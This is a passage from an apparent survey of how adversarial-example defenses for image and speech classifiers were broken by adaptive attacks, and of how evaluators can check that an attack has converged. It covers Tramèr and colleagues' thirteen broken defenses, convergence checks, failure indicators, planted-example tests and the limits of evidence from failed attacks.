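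| Temporal Dependency | Rejects speech recordings whose parts and whole give different transcripts | Attacks did not make the transcripts agree | Circumvented |
| Mixup Inference | Blends the input with other images and averages the predictions | Handled the random blending poorly | Fell to about the accuracy of the base model (ℓ∞, 8/255) |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and fills them in again | Handled the deletion and filling-in poorly | 35% → 15%; with adversarial training 50% → 32% (ℓ∞, 8/255) |
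| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Trains one detector per class on adversarial examples | Used an inconsistent loss | 30% → 11% and 55% → 37%, for two versions (ℓ∞, 8/255) |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Rejects images that react unusually to noise or to a further attack | Used a more complicated attack than the defense required | Circumvented |

Both claims fail despite the mismatched budgets, because the new attacks stayed within the smaller budget in each case. Every change within 0.031 is also within 0.1, so an attack that reduces EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% at the smaller budget reduces it at least as far at the larger one. For the same model and images, the designers' figure of 13.55% was therefore at least nine times too high. Against the Fourier defense, an attacker needs to change about 15 pixels on a typical image, well within the allowance of 55.

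EMPIR's evaluation also contained an error, according to Zimmermann and colleagues. The attack tried to move each image away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label. These labels are the same if the model classifies the original image correctly, but if it doesn't, the attack may correct the mistake.

Suppose a model classifies 70 of 100 clean images correctly, and an attack changes its answer on every image. The 70 correct answers become wrong. If 10 of the 30 wrong answers become right, the evaluator reports 10% accuracy. The true figure is zero, since the attacker could have left those 30 images unchanged. EMPIR was the only one of the six defenses whose original attack passed the planted-example check, because the attack worked and the designers' only mistake was giving it the wrong label.

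Temporal Dependency is the only defense in the group that protects speech recognition. It relies on the way words in speech depend on the words around them. The defense transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. In an ordinary recording of "please close the kitchen window", the first half might give "please close the" both times. If an attacker alters the recording so that the full transcript reads "open the front door", the first half alone may still give "please close the". To get past the detector, the attacker must also make the first part produce the opening words of the new sentence.

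### k-Winners-Take-All

Most networks apply a function to the output of each layer, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) instead proposes a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. The best-performing version kept the largest 10% of values.

Suppose a layer outputs (0.90, 0.50, 0.49), and the next layer multiplies these values by 1, 2 and −2 and adds the results. With ReLU, the sum is 0.90 + 1.00 − 0.98 = 0.92. If the attacker changes the image so that the third value rises to 0.51, the sum falls only to 0.88.

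If the layer keeps only its two largest values, the sum is at first 0.90 + 1.00 = 1.90. When the third value rises to 0.51, it replaces the second, and the sum drops to 0.90 − 1.02 = −0.12. The gradient at the original image did not reflect this drop, because the third value was switched off there and its slope was zero.

The designers wanted such jumps and say the function is meant to destroy the gradients that white-box attacks need. They also prove that in a sufficiently wide layer, even a small change to the input will very probably alter which values the layer keeps. An attacker taking small steps therefore keeps crossing from one linear piece of the function to another, and the gradient on one piece may not help predict the gradient on the next.

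The designers of k-Winners-Take-All ran several gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. An ordinary ReLU network fell to 0% accuracy, while one using k-Winners-Take-All kept 13.1%. With adversarial training, the ReLU network kept 43.6% and the k-Winners-Take-All network kept 50.7%, which Tramèr and colleagues quote as 50.0%. The designers plotted the loss around a test image and concluded that its high irregularity explained why their models resisted gradient-based attacks. It does explain why the attacks failed, but an irregular loss can make adversarial examples harder to find without removing any.

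The designers knew of Athalye and colleagues' warning that a defense with masked gradients may do worse against black-box attacks than white-box ones, so they also tested adversarial examples made on another network. The version without adversarial training kept 62.6% accuracy on these, compared with 13.1% under gradient attacks. The designers were reassured that the black-box attack had done less damage. But such transfer attacks often fail on vulnerable models, and the gradient attacks were weak too, so the test compared two weak attacks.

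Tramèr and colleagues attacked this defense by averaging the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the normally trained network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

A hundred steps of the attack would require two million gradients for each image, compared with a hundred for plain PGD. This difference in computation helps explain why a designer running standard attacks would not have found these examples.

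The second result is more surprising because adversarial training usually gives a network real robustness. The designers' own ReLU network, trained this way, kept 43.6% accuracy under their attacks. Replacing ReLU seems to have removed that protection, probably because the new function also interfered with PGD during training. The network would then have learned to resist weak adversarial examples but not the stronger ones that averaging could find.

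### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann presented this detector at ICML in 2019. It is a real counterpart to the noise detector described earlier, but it looks at the logits and not only at the label. For each image, it measures how much the predicted class's lead over another class shrinks when it adds random noise η, and compares the answer with what is normal for that pair of classes:

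$$s = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\mathrm{lead}(x) - \mathrm{lead}(x+\eta)\big] - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the shrinkage on ordinary images. The detector repeats this for every other class and rejects the image if any score is too high.

Suppose that on ordinary dog photographs, noise reduces the lead of "dog" over "cat" by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Noise reduces the lead on one dog photograph from 5.0 to 4.4, a reduction of 0.6, so its score is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.2 = 0.5. An attacker alters a cat photograph until "dog" leads by 0.1. Noise puts "cat" back in the lead by 1.9, a reduction of 2.0, so the score is 7.5. A detector that rejects scores above 3 accepts the dog photograph and rejects the altered cat photograph.

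The designers reported that their detector caught 71.4% of adversarial images.

Tramèr and colleagues used feature matching to make each altered image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. In the example, the altered cat image would need a dog lead of 5.0 without noise and an average of 4.4 with it. Its score would then be 0.5, the same as the real dog image's.

After this attack, the detector caught 0% of the adversarial images, less than it would have caught by rejecting a few images at random. The attack had made the adversarial images look more normal, by the detector's measure, than some ordinary photographs.

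Changing the threshold would not fix this. If the adversarial images score about the same as typical ordinary ones, a threshold low enough to catch them would also reject many of the ordinary images. The detector would have to measure something that the attacker could not copy within the budget.

### Ensemble Diversity

At ICML in 2019, Pang and colleagues proposed training the networks in an ensemble to make different mistakes. All the networks learn to give the right answer, but a term in the training loss rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong answers. Given a picture of a cat, one network might rank "dog" second while another ranks "bird" second. The defense averages their predictions, and the designers hoped that a change to the picture that pushed one network toward "dog" would not push the others the same way.

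The paper reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. That budget is about a third of the usual 8/255, so the figure is not directly comparable with most others in the table.

Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% by changing only PGD's step size, number of steps and number of random restarts.

Suppose PGD takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel can reach the edge of its allowed range only if all ten steps go the same way. If the first two go the wrong way, the pixel ends at 60% of the budget. If PGD starts from a random point halfway toward the wrong edge, even ten correct steps take the pixel only halfway toward the correct edge. With steps of a quarter of the budget, the pixel could reach the correct edge from that same point in six steps, leaving four to correct mistakes.

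More steps help when the best direction to change one pixel depends on the other pixels. This is likely with an ensemble, because a change that first helps against one network may later have to be replaced by one that works against the ensemble's average. PGD can make that correction only by taking a step and recomputing the gradient.

Restarts help when PGD gets stuck from only some starting points. If it succeeds from 30% of starting points on an image, a single run will usually fail and the image will be counted as robust, but ten independent runs have a 97% chance of breaking it. Restarts don't help if every start fails for the same reason, such as a step size that is too small.

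These changes interact, so how much each one lowers accuracy depends on what the evaluator has already changed. For example, adding a hundred steps to an attack may barely lower accuracy if each step is tiny.

Breaking Ensemble Diversity with better PGD settings probably does not count as an adaptive attack in any strong sense, because the settings use almost nothing about how the defense works. A careful evaluator would have tried them on an undefended network too. The designers' main mistake was stopping their own attack before it had finished. A reviewer of Tramèr and colleagues' paper noticed that many of the breaks came from tuning PGD and asked how many of the thirteen defenses needed a carefully designed attack.

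### ME-Net

*ME-Net* (2019) describes a defense that deletes a random share of an image's pixels and reconstructs them before classification. The defense assumes that natural images have a simple large-scale structure that adversarial changes lack. It fills in the missing pixels using matrix estimation, which estimates that structure from the remaining pixels.

In the simplest structure, every row of an image is a multiple of every other row. Suppose a tiny grayscale image has 0.20 and 0.40 in its top row and 0.30 and 0.60 in its bottom row. If ME-Net deletes the 0.60, it can recover it as 0.30 × 0.40/0.20 = 0.60. If an attacker had raised that pixel to 0.63, the deletion would remove the change.

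If the attacker raises the 0.40 to 0.43 instead, and the defense keeps that pixel, the filled-in pixel becomes 0.30 × 0.43/0.20 = 0.645. It has moved by 0.045, more than the attacker's own change of 0.03. The reconstruction can therefore remove an adversarial change or spread it, depending on which pixels the defense deletes, so an attacker looks for changes that survive on average.

The designers trained the network on many such reconstructions and reported that ME-Net consistently improved on the best earlier results under strong black-box and white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues set out to test ME-Net's CIFAR-10 accuracies of 35% without adversarial training and 50% with it.

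Tramèr and colleagues combined EOT for the random deletions with BPDA for the reconstruction. Accuracy fell to 15% without adversarial training and to 32% with it.

The break is only partial. An undefended network has essentially no accuracy at a budget of 8/255, so 15% is a real improvement unless a better attack removes it. Some of that improvement probably comes from the training rather than the reconstruction, since the classifier was moderately robust even without the preprocessing.

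Adding ME-Net to adversarial training appears to have made the model less robust. The combination kept 32% accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% for adversarial training alone at the same budget, and the adversarially trained ReLU network in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* kept 43.6%. The networks and attacks differ, so a gap of two or three points would mean little, but ME-Net's result is more than ten points below both. The designers' figure of 50% had suggested that ME-Net improved robustness.

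### Asymmetrical Adversarial Training

Asymmetrical adversarial training builds a separate detector for each class. The dog detector, for example, learns to give high scores to dog photographs and low scores to everything else. The training is asymmetrical because an attack alters only the images from other classes, raising their dog scores as far as the perturbation limit allows. The detector thus learns to reject cat photographs altered to score as dogs.

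The designers used the detectors in two ways. The first version runs an ordinary classifier, then uses the detector for the predicted class to check the answer. The second has no separate classifier and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, rejecting the image if that score is too low.

Either way, an attack must meet two conditions, and maximizing the sum of the two values can mislead it. Suppose an altered cat image fools the first version if the classifier's lead for "dog" and the dog detector's score are both above zero. One image has a lead of 6 and a detector score of −2. Another has a lead of 1 and a score of 1. The first has the higher sum, 4 against 2, but the defense rejects it and accepts the second. An attack that maximizes the sum may therefore move away from an image that already fools the defense.

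Tramèr and colleagues used a consistent loss instead and tried different target classes. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% for the other.

The remaining robustness is plausible because each detector was trained on adversarial examples made against it. In this respect the defense differs from k-Winners-Take-All, where the training examples were probably weak.

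### Total and partial breaks

Summaries of the study often say that it broke all thirteen defenses, which is fair if "broken" means that the published claim was wrong, but the defenses differed in how much robustness they had left. An attacker can defeat k-Winners-Take-All, Ensemble Diversity and The Odds are Odd on practically every image, and EMPIR on all but 1.5%. ME-Net and Asymmetrical Adversarial Training were less robust than their designers had said but more robust than an undefended network.

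Mixup Inference is added to an existing model and changes only how the model makes predictions. It blends the input with randomly chosen images, classifies the blends and averages the results. Blending weakens an adversarial change. If half of each blend comes from the input, a change of 8/255 becomes 4/255. But blending weakens the rest of the input just as much, so the classifier also has less of the original object to recognize.

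Under an attack that averaged the gradient over many different blends, accuracy fell to about what the base model has without Mixup Inference.

Suppose a base model has 45% robust accuracy, and its designers report 55% after adding a defense. If a new attack brings accuracy back down to 45%, the system has lost only 10 points, but the defense's entire reported improvement is gone. A table that lists only final accuracy would make this defense look better than one that fell from 13% to zero, although neither defense improved robustness.

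The figure for Mixup Inference may also be too high. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the new attack, although better than the original, still missed too many planted adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues had said that someone could improve the attack. They aimed to test the defense's claim, which an attack can disprove well before it finds every adversarial example.

### What thirteen chosen defenses cannot show

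Thirteen failures out of thirteen would be strong evidence that nearly all defenses fail if the team had drawn the thirteen at random from a long list. In that case, a failure rate below 79% would be hard to believe, because even a 79% rate would produce thirteen failures in a row only about 5% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues did not choose the thirteen defenses at random, so this calculation does not apply. A team looking for instructive examples may prefer defenses with interesting faults, which would make the failure rate in the sample too high. But these defenses came from leading conferences and their designers had tried adaptive attacks, so they may be better than average, which would make the rate too low. Nobody can tell from the study which effect is larger. Reviewers had worried about how the team chose the defenses, according to the NeurIPS meta-review, which calls the paper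 valuable "although being not perfect".

The sample also underrepresents adversarial training, the approach with the best record. A reviewer pointed out that Tramèr and colleagues mainly tested other kinds of defenses, even though researchers had proposed many variants of adversarial training by then. The thirteen results are therefore weak evidence of how often those variants fail.

Another reviewer, who worked in computer security, objected that the paper did not specify which attacker each defense was meant to stop. "White-box" can mean access to gradients, output scores, training data, or some combination of these. The objection matters most to anyone who wants to use one of these defenses against a weaker attacker. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether defenses that fail against an adaptive white-box attacker might still work against one who knows less. The study of the thirteen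 defenses cannot answer this, because a successful white-box attack disproves only a claim of robustness to white-box attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that some of their strategies worked on several defenses, but no single one would have been enough for all thirteen. Averaging gradients over 20,000 noisy copies would not have helped against EMPIR, and better PGD settings alone would not have made an altered cat image pass the noise test in *The Odds are Odd*. Later papers have made the attacks sound more uniform than they were. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), for example, says that all thirteen defenses "could be broken using similar adaptive strategies".

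## How can one tell that an attack has not converged?

The Ensemble Diversity paper evaluated its defense with only ten steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues suspected from two odd results in the paper that the attacks had not converged, meaning that more steps would still have raised the loss. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble kept 30.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model. PGD also tended to do less damage from a random starting point than from the original image.

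An attack can also stop making progress too early, for instance because the defense masks its gradient. In both cases the reported accuracy is too high. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues turned these and others into checks in their 2019 guidelines.

### Comparisons a sound attack must pass

Most of the checks compare two attackers, one of whom can do everything the other can and more. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so if the stronger attacker does worse, something is wrong with its attack.

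| Check | Why it should hold | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Many-step attacks beat single-step ones | An attacker with many steps can take just one | The attack is stuck, or its steps are too large |
| A larger budget never lowers the success rate | It allows every change that the smaller one allows | The search is faulty |
| With no budget, attacks always succeed | The attacker can swap in an image of another class | The evaluator is applying the attack incorrectly |
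| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks and random search | A white-box attacker can ignore the gradient | The defense masks gradients |
| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | A finished attack has nothing left to gain | The attack stopped too soon |
| An adaptive attack beats standard ones | An adaptive attacker can also run the standard ones | The new attack has a bug or a poor loss |

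Sabre failed the first check. On spoken commands, its accuracy was 91.2% under FGSM, 95.4% after seven steps of PGD and 95.7% after twenty. Diallo and Patras replied that standard attack code also alters inputs the model already gets wrong, and may make the model classify them correctly. That could explain why accuracy rose, but the evaluation is still inadequate because the attack barely worked. The model was wrong on 16.4% of unmodified recordings, and even if seven-step PGD corrected all of those errors, it caused new errors on at most 4.6% of recordings.

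When an attack does worse with many steps than with one, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single input. The loss should mostly move in the attacker's favor. If it doesn't, smaller steps may help.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that attacks on image classifiers trained on voting data failed the second check. Against one network, the success of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, did not rise steadily with the budget. Two other networks had gradients of zero. The models often assigned full confidence to one of two answers, and rounding in the computer's arithmetic caused the problem. Modifying the loss function overcame it.

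Diallo and Patras also rejected the comparison with black-box attacks and random noise, because their threat model covered only attacks that use gradients. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can ignore it and use only the loss. He is right, since a threat model does not restrict the attacker's choice of method.

For random search, Carlini and colleagues recommend testing about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand random changes each. They also recommend comparing attacks image by image, because an average can hide images that only the black-box attack breaks. Those images are the best place to look for the fault.

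A failed check can be caused by the defended model rather than the attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested random input changes on the generative classifier, one of the thirteen defenses they evaluated, and its accuracy on MNIST fell below 50% after a few thousand tries. They then found that the model's predictions varied so much that it mislabeled even unmodified digits 5 to 10% of the time.

PGD usually converges within 100 to 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, though Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million. An attack can also pass the doubling check because it is stuck, not because it has converged. When the two-pixel classifier's logits are 1,000 times too large, PGD started from the original image never moves, so ten steps and ten thousand give the same result. Removing the budget exposes the problem, because PGD still doesn't move.

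Some papers avoid the question by how they define robust accuracy. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes it as accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps. An attack that hasn't converged then still gives a correct figure, but the figure doesn't measure accuracy under the worst allowed change.

If an adaptive attack does worse than plain PGD, the evaluator can try it on a model known to be weak or deliberately built to be weak. An attack that fails there too is probably broken.

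### Results that no defense could achieve

Some robust accuracies are too high for any defense to achieve. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn every image the same gray, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

The paper on Error Correcting Codes, another of the thirteen defenses, reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget. It plotted accuracy against budget and called the steep fall "crucial evidence" that the defense did not rely on masked gradients, but the fall shows only that the paper's attack worked on some images. Tramèr and colleagues read the remaining 40% as a clear sign of masking. They removed the numerically unstable steps from the attack and changed its loss, which reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. They then targeted each wrong class from five random starts and kept any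 success along the way, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

Other norms have limits too. Half of all MNIST digits lie within an ℓ2 distance of 9 of a digit with a different label, so a claim that attackers typically need larger changes than that cannot be right. Tramèr and colleagues cite research in which changing 25 pixels was enough to alter people's answers, so the claim that the Fourier defense kept over 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels was implausible, though not strictly impossible.

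### Reading an accuracy curve

A curve of accuracy against budget lets a reader apply several of these checks at once. Suppose the designers of an invented ten-class defense report these results on a balanced test set:

| Budget | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2/255 | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| 4/255 | 71% | 63% | 73% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 66% | 58% |
| 16/255 | 49% | 61% | 45% |
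| 128/255 | 38% | 55% | 31% |

Up to 4/255 nothing looks wrong. PGD does the most damage and the black-box attack the least.

Accuracy under PGD rises from 63% at 4/255 to 66% at 8/255. The adversarial examples that PGD found at 4/255 are also within the larger budget, so the evaluator could have reused them and reported 63% or less.

At the same perturbation budget, one step of FGSM reduces accuracy to 60%, while twenty steps of PGD reduce it only to 66%. The black-box attack reduces it further than either, to 58%, which suggests that the defense masks gradients at larger perturbations.

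No defense could achieve the results in the last row. A budget of 128/255 is enough to turn every image gray, so true robust accuracy there is at most 10%, and even the black-box attack missed many adversarial examples. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 58%, but the curve can't show how much lower it is.

Some attacks look for the smallest successful change to each image. The evaluator then plots accuracy at each budget by counting how many of those changes fit within it. Accuracy plotted this way can never rise as the budget grows, however poor the attack, so its steady fall is no evidence that the attack works.

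The paper on k-Winners-Take-All had no such curve, which Tramèr and colleagues say made masking harder to spot. Some of its attacks minimized the ℓ2 norm, although the designers measured success in the ℓ∞ norm. Those attacks should have done much worse than the ones built for ℓ∞, but the results were often within a few points of each other, which was another clue.

### Indicators of attack failure

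A results table can show that an attack failed, but seldom why. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) proposed six automatic measurements, each linked to a particular fault and a way to fix it.

| Indicator | When it fires | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, at random points very near the image | Average over random draws or noisy copies |
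| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The best loss is still improving near the end | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified model but not the real defense | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no budget | Change the loss |

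The indicator for incomplete optimization divides the improvement in the loss over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run, and flags the attack when this ratio reaches 1%. Suppose the best loss rises from 0.50 to 2.00 after 90 steps and to 2.06 after 100. The last ten steps account for 0.06 of the 1.56 total improvement, or 3.8%, so the attack needs more steps.

The PGD code in four widely used attack libraries had a bug, called silent success, that made it return the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model. The bug affected 23% of the images in the original attack on k-Winners-Take-All.

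Pintor and colleagues check the first two indicators on ten images before running the full attack, since either problem would make the run useless. They re-tested seven defenses with known faults, using 100 images for each. The third column gives the lower of the accuracies from two versions of APGD with different losses.

| Defense | Original attack | APGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
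| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection, a detector | 75% | 2% | 3% |

At least one indicator fired for every original attack. None fired for PGD on an undefended network or on an adversarially trained one, which kept 48% accuracy. APGD alone was enough for four of the seven defenses, so the diagnosis mattered most for the other three. Two indicators still fired on k-Winners-Take-All after the repairs, apparently correctly, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the defense's accuracy to almost zero by averaging over ten times as many noisy copies.

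The indicators are less convincing on models that nobody has broken. Pintor and colleagues ran both versions of APGD on six published robust models. For every model, the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images with both versions, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. But an attack that gets stuck far from the original image can still search effectively within 8/255, and they did not show that a better loss lowers the accuracy of these models. A triggered indicator is a reason to try another attack, but weak evidence that the published figures are wrong.

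Pintor and colleagues say that the last two repairs, which require a new loss or a better model of the defense, are hard to automate.

### Planting adversarial examples

Zimmermann and colleagues test an attack on a problem with a known answer. For each test image, they create many slightly altered copies well inside the budget and at least one copy at its edge. They then replace only the defended network's last layer with a new one trained to separate the two groups. The edge copies are adversarial examples for this new network, so an attack that finds none has failed.

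Suppose the network reduces each image to a single number before its last layer. A cat photograph and its slightly altered copies give values from 1.0 to 1.4, and a copy at the edge of the allowed perturbation gives 2.0. A new last layer that changes its answer at 1.7 separates that copy from the other images. Because that copy changes the answer, an attack that never gets past 1.7 has missed an input that works and is too weak to support a claim about the original defense.

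The tester can make the test harder by moving the threshold toward 2.0, which leaves fewer images beyond it. Zimmermann and colleagues tried this on one defense with three attacks that had reduced its accuracy to 32%, 8% and 0.7%. As the test got harder, the two weaker attacks found fewer of the planted examples, while the strongest still found them all.

Detectors need two tests. In the first, the planted example must get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this test if the detector rarely rejects anything on the new problem. The second test therefore requires the attack to find an example that the detector rejects.

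Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to find a planted adversarial example for 95% of images. They tested thirteen published evaluations, all of them flawed, and eleven failed. Two of the eleven concerned defenses that nobody had yet broken, so the test predicted weaknesses that were not already known. For one of these defenses, by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The code had let part of the network keep changing during the attack. With that part frozen and 75 steps of PGD instead of 20, the attack passed the test, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%. The other defense was a detector whose designers had attacked only the classifier. Feature matching reduced its accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

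The test also flagged the original evaluation of The Odds are Odd. Tramèr and colleagues had seen no clear warning signs in that evaluation, but it reported little beyond detection rates, so readers had almost nothing to check.

### Where the planted-example test goes wrong

Two of the thirteen flawed evaluations passed the test. The test can't catch EMPIR's mistake about labels, because the modified network classifies every original image correctly. The other evaluation passed because the test was too easy, since random changes found a planted example more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every attack with random search.

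They also recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. Designers who want to pass therefore have some room to keep easing the test, and the main safeguard against this is the comparison with random search.

Because all thirteen original evaluations were weak, the study can't show how often the test would reject a sound one. The closest evidence is that four of the later attacks that broke these defenses also failed the test, including Bryniarski and colleagues' 2021 attack on the honeypot defense. Zimmermann and colleagues take this to mean that even stronger attacks exist. These failures also mean that an attack can fail the test and still disprove a defense's claim.

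The standard version of the test works only for networks with an ordinary linear last layer. Designers of other defenses have to build their own version and might make mistakes in it too.

### Newer tools

Another way to test convergence is to measure how much the loss could still rise. The first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, estimates this from the gradient g at the current image x′:

$$c(x') = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - (x'-x)\cdot g$$

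On the original two-pixel classifier, FOSC is about 0.09 after the first step of PGD and zero at the final image, (0.50, 0.60). It is also zero wherever the gradient vanishes, so a low value is reassuring only if the gradient is usable. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues used FOSC-based diagnostics to show that TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings.

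Other researchers test the attack software itself. *AttackBench* (2024) compares gradient-based attacks under the same limit on queries to the model and scores each by how close it comes to the best possible solution. The comparison revealed programming faults that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) present the resulting ranking in *Evaluating the Evaluators* as a way to choose a reliable attack for later evaluations. The ranking can help evaluators avoid buggy attacks, but Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest on every model, so even the top-ranked one may fail against a new defense.

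## What does a failed adaptive attack prove?

A failed adaptive attack shows only that one search, with one loss and one set of settings, found no adversarial example. The attack can miss adversarial examples even if it passes every convergence check. A successful attack, by contrast, produces an image that anyone can check by measuring its distance from the original and running the defended model on it.

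Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes the same asymmetry throughout computer security. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because a break-in may still happen. Herley had used the same six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't show that nobody will guess it later.

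A single successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is enough to keep a system safe, but no evidence can refute the claim that a measure is necessary, because that would require a system known to be safe without it. Herley concludes that security advice tends to pile up, since new attacks justify new measures and no observation justifies dropping old ones.

A designer who publishes a defense claims that it keeps a model correct against attacks within a budget, and attackers can test that claim. Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that scientists put the most trust in claims that have survived determined attempts to refute them. Carlini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to defenses. They call robustness a "negative goal", meaning that designers have to show that no attack works, and they think the only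 reason to believe in a defense is that a serious attempt to break it has failed.

### Limits of the asymmetry

Herley's argument depends on the future being unknown, but a claim about a fixed model, a fixed budget and a fixed set of test images isn't about the future. The budget allows a finite number of images, and the model already classifies each one correctly or incorrectly. The obstacle to a proof is computing time, so researchers can prove that a model is robust on those images when the computation is feasible.

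A robustness certificate can also refute some claims that a particular method is necessary for robustness. For example, a certificate for a network that was not adversarially trained could refute the claim that only adversarially trained networks can be robust, while no number of failed attacks on that network could.

One adversarial example refutes a claim that a particular image is robust, but most designers claim a percentage. A designer who reports 50% robust accuracy already accepts that the model fails on half the images. Breaking 55 images in a random sample of 100 doesn't refute that figure, because a model with exactly 50% robust accuracy would fail on at least 55 images in about 18% of such samples. Breaking 550 out of 1,000 would be convincing evidence against it, because such a model would fail on at least that many in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

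A refutation also depends on the attack being correct, and the first attack on Fort's defense was faulty. When an observation contradicts a theory, the fault may lie in the equipment, which philosophers of science call the Duhem-Quine problem.

Breaking a defense does not discredit the idea behind it. Tramèr and colleagues accept that some versions of the techniques they attacked may improve robustness, but they want strong adaptive tests before anyone claims this. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories and theorems do. A designer can respond to an attack by narrowing the claim or changing the defense.

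### Some weak defense stops any given attack

Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem": for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust.

A single added rule can make PGD fail on the two-pixel classifier. Starting from (0.60, 0.50), PGD ends at (0.50, 0.60), which the classifier labels B. Suppose the defender adds a rule that labels exactly that image A. The slopes elsewhere don't change, so PGD still moves to that corner of the budget and stays there, even with more steps or random starts. An evaluator whose code returns only the last image will record the input as robust, although (0.50, 0.59) is also within the budget and the classifier still labels it B.

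Random search would expose this defense, because about one allowed image in 64 gets the label B. The defender could then add rules against the images that random search found, and so on.

Tramèr and colleagues say that defenses built only to stop known attacks are generally not interesting. But a designer who keeps patching a defense until those attacks fail may build a similar one by accident. The researchers therefore recommend using attacks on earlier defenses only as a sanity check and moving the results of non-adaptive attacks to an appendix.

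The theorem doesn't apply to an attack that tries every allowed image, because no weak defense can stop it. If a model is not robust on an image, at least one allowed change fools it, and an exhaustive search will find that change. For a two-pixel image with 8-bit values, a budget of 0.10 allows only about 2,600 images, so a computer can check them all, but a CIFAR-10 image has far too many to check. The theorem is therefore a warning about practical attacks, and it doesn't rule out proving that a model is robust.

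### How much evidence is a failed attack?

A failed attack is good evidence of robustness if it would probably have succeeded against a weak defense. Herley and van Oorschot cite the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls a test severe if a false claim would be unlikely to pass it. FGSM is not a severe test of a defense that masks gradients, because FGSM would probably fail even if the defense were not robust.

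Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed defenses are robust and the other 950 are weak. An attack that breaks half of the weak ones leaves 475 of them, along with the 50 robust ones, so a surviving defense has a 50 in 525 chance of being robust, or about 10%. An attack that breaks 95% of the weak defenses leaves about 47 of them, which raises the chance to about 51%.

In general, if p is the chance that a defense is robust before the test, and w is the share of weak defenses that the attack breaks, then

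$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{attack fails}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-w)}$$

| Share of weak defenses the attack breaks | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 67% |
| 95% | 51% | 95% |
| 99% | 84% | 99% |

A reader's confidence in a defense after a failed attack depends heavily on how likely they thought it was to be robust beforehand. Two readers who agree about how good the attack was can still disagree about the defense if one of them expects most new defenses to be weak.

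A second failed attack adds evidence only if it could have succeeded where the first one failed. Suppose a defense has a 5% chance of being robust, and each of two attacks breaks half of the weak defenses. Surviving the first attack raises that chance to about 10%. Surviving the second raises it to about 17% if the attacks fail for unrelated reasons, but leaves it at about 10% if they always fail on the same defenses.

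This calculation treats every defense as either robust or weak, although real defenses can be partly robust. It also assumes that an attack never mistakenly appears to break a robust defense.

The hardest number to estimate is w. Evaluators can try an attack on defenses that others have broken, but that sample leaves out weak defenses that no one has broken yet. The designer of a new defense may also have built it with existing attacks in mind, so an attack's past record can overstate its chances. Planting adversarial examples, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, gives a more direct estimate, but only for a modified version of the defense. The attacker's skill also matters. Carlini broke the honeypot defense with a loss that the defense's designers had tried without success.

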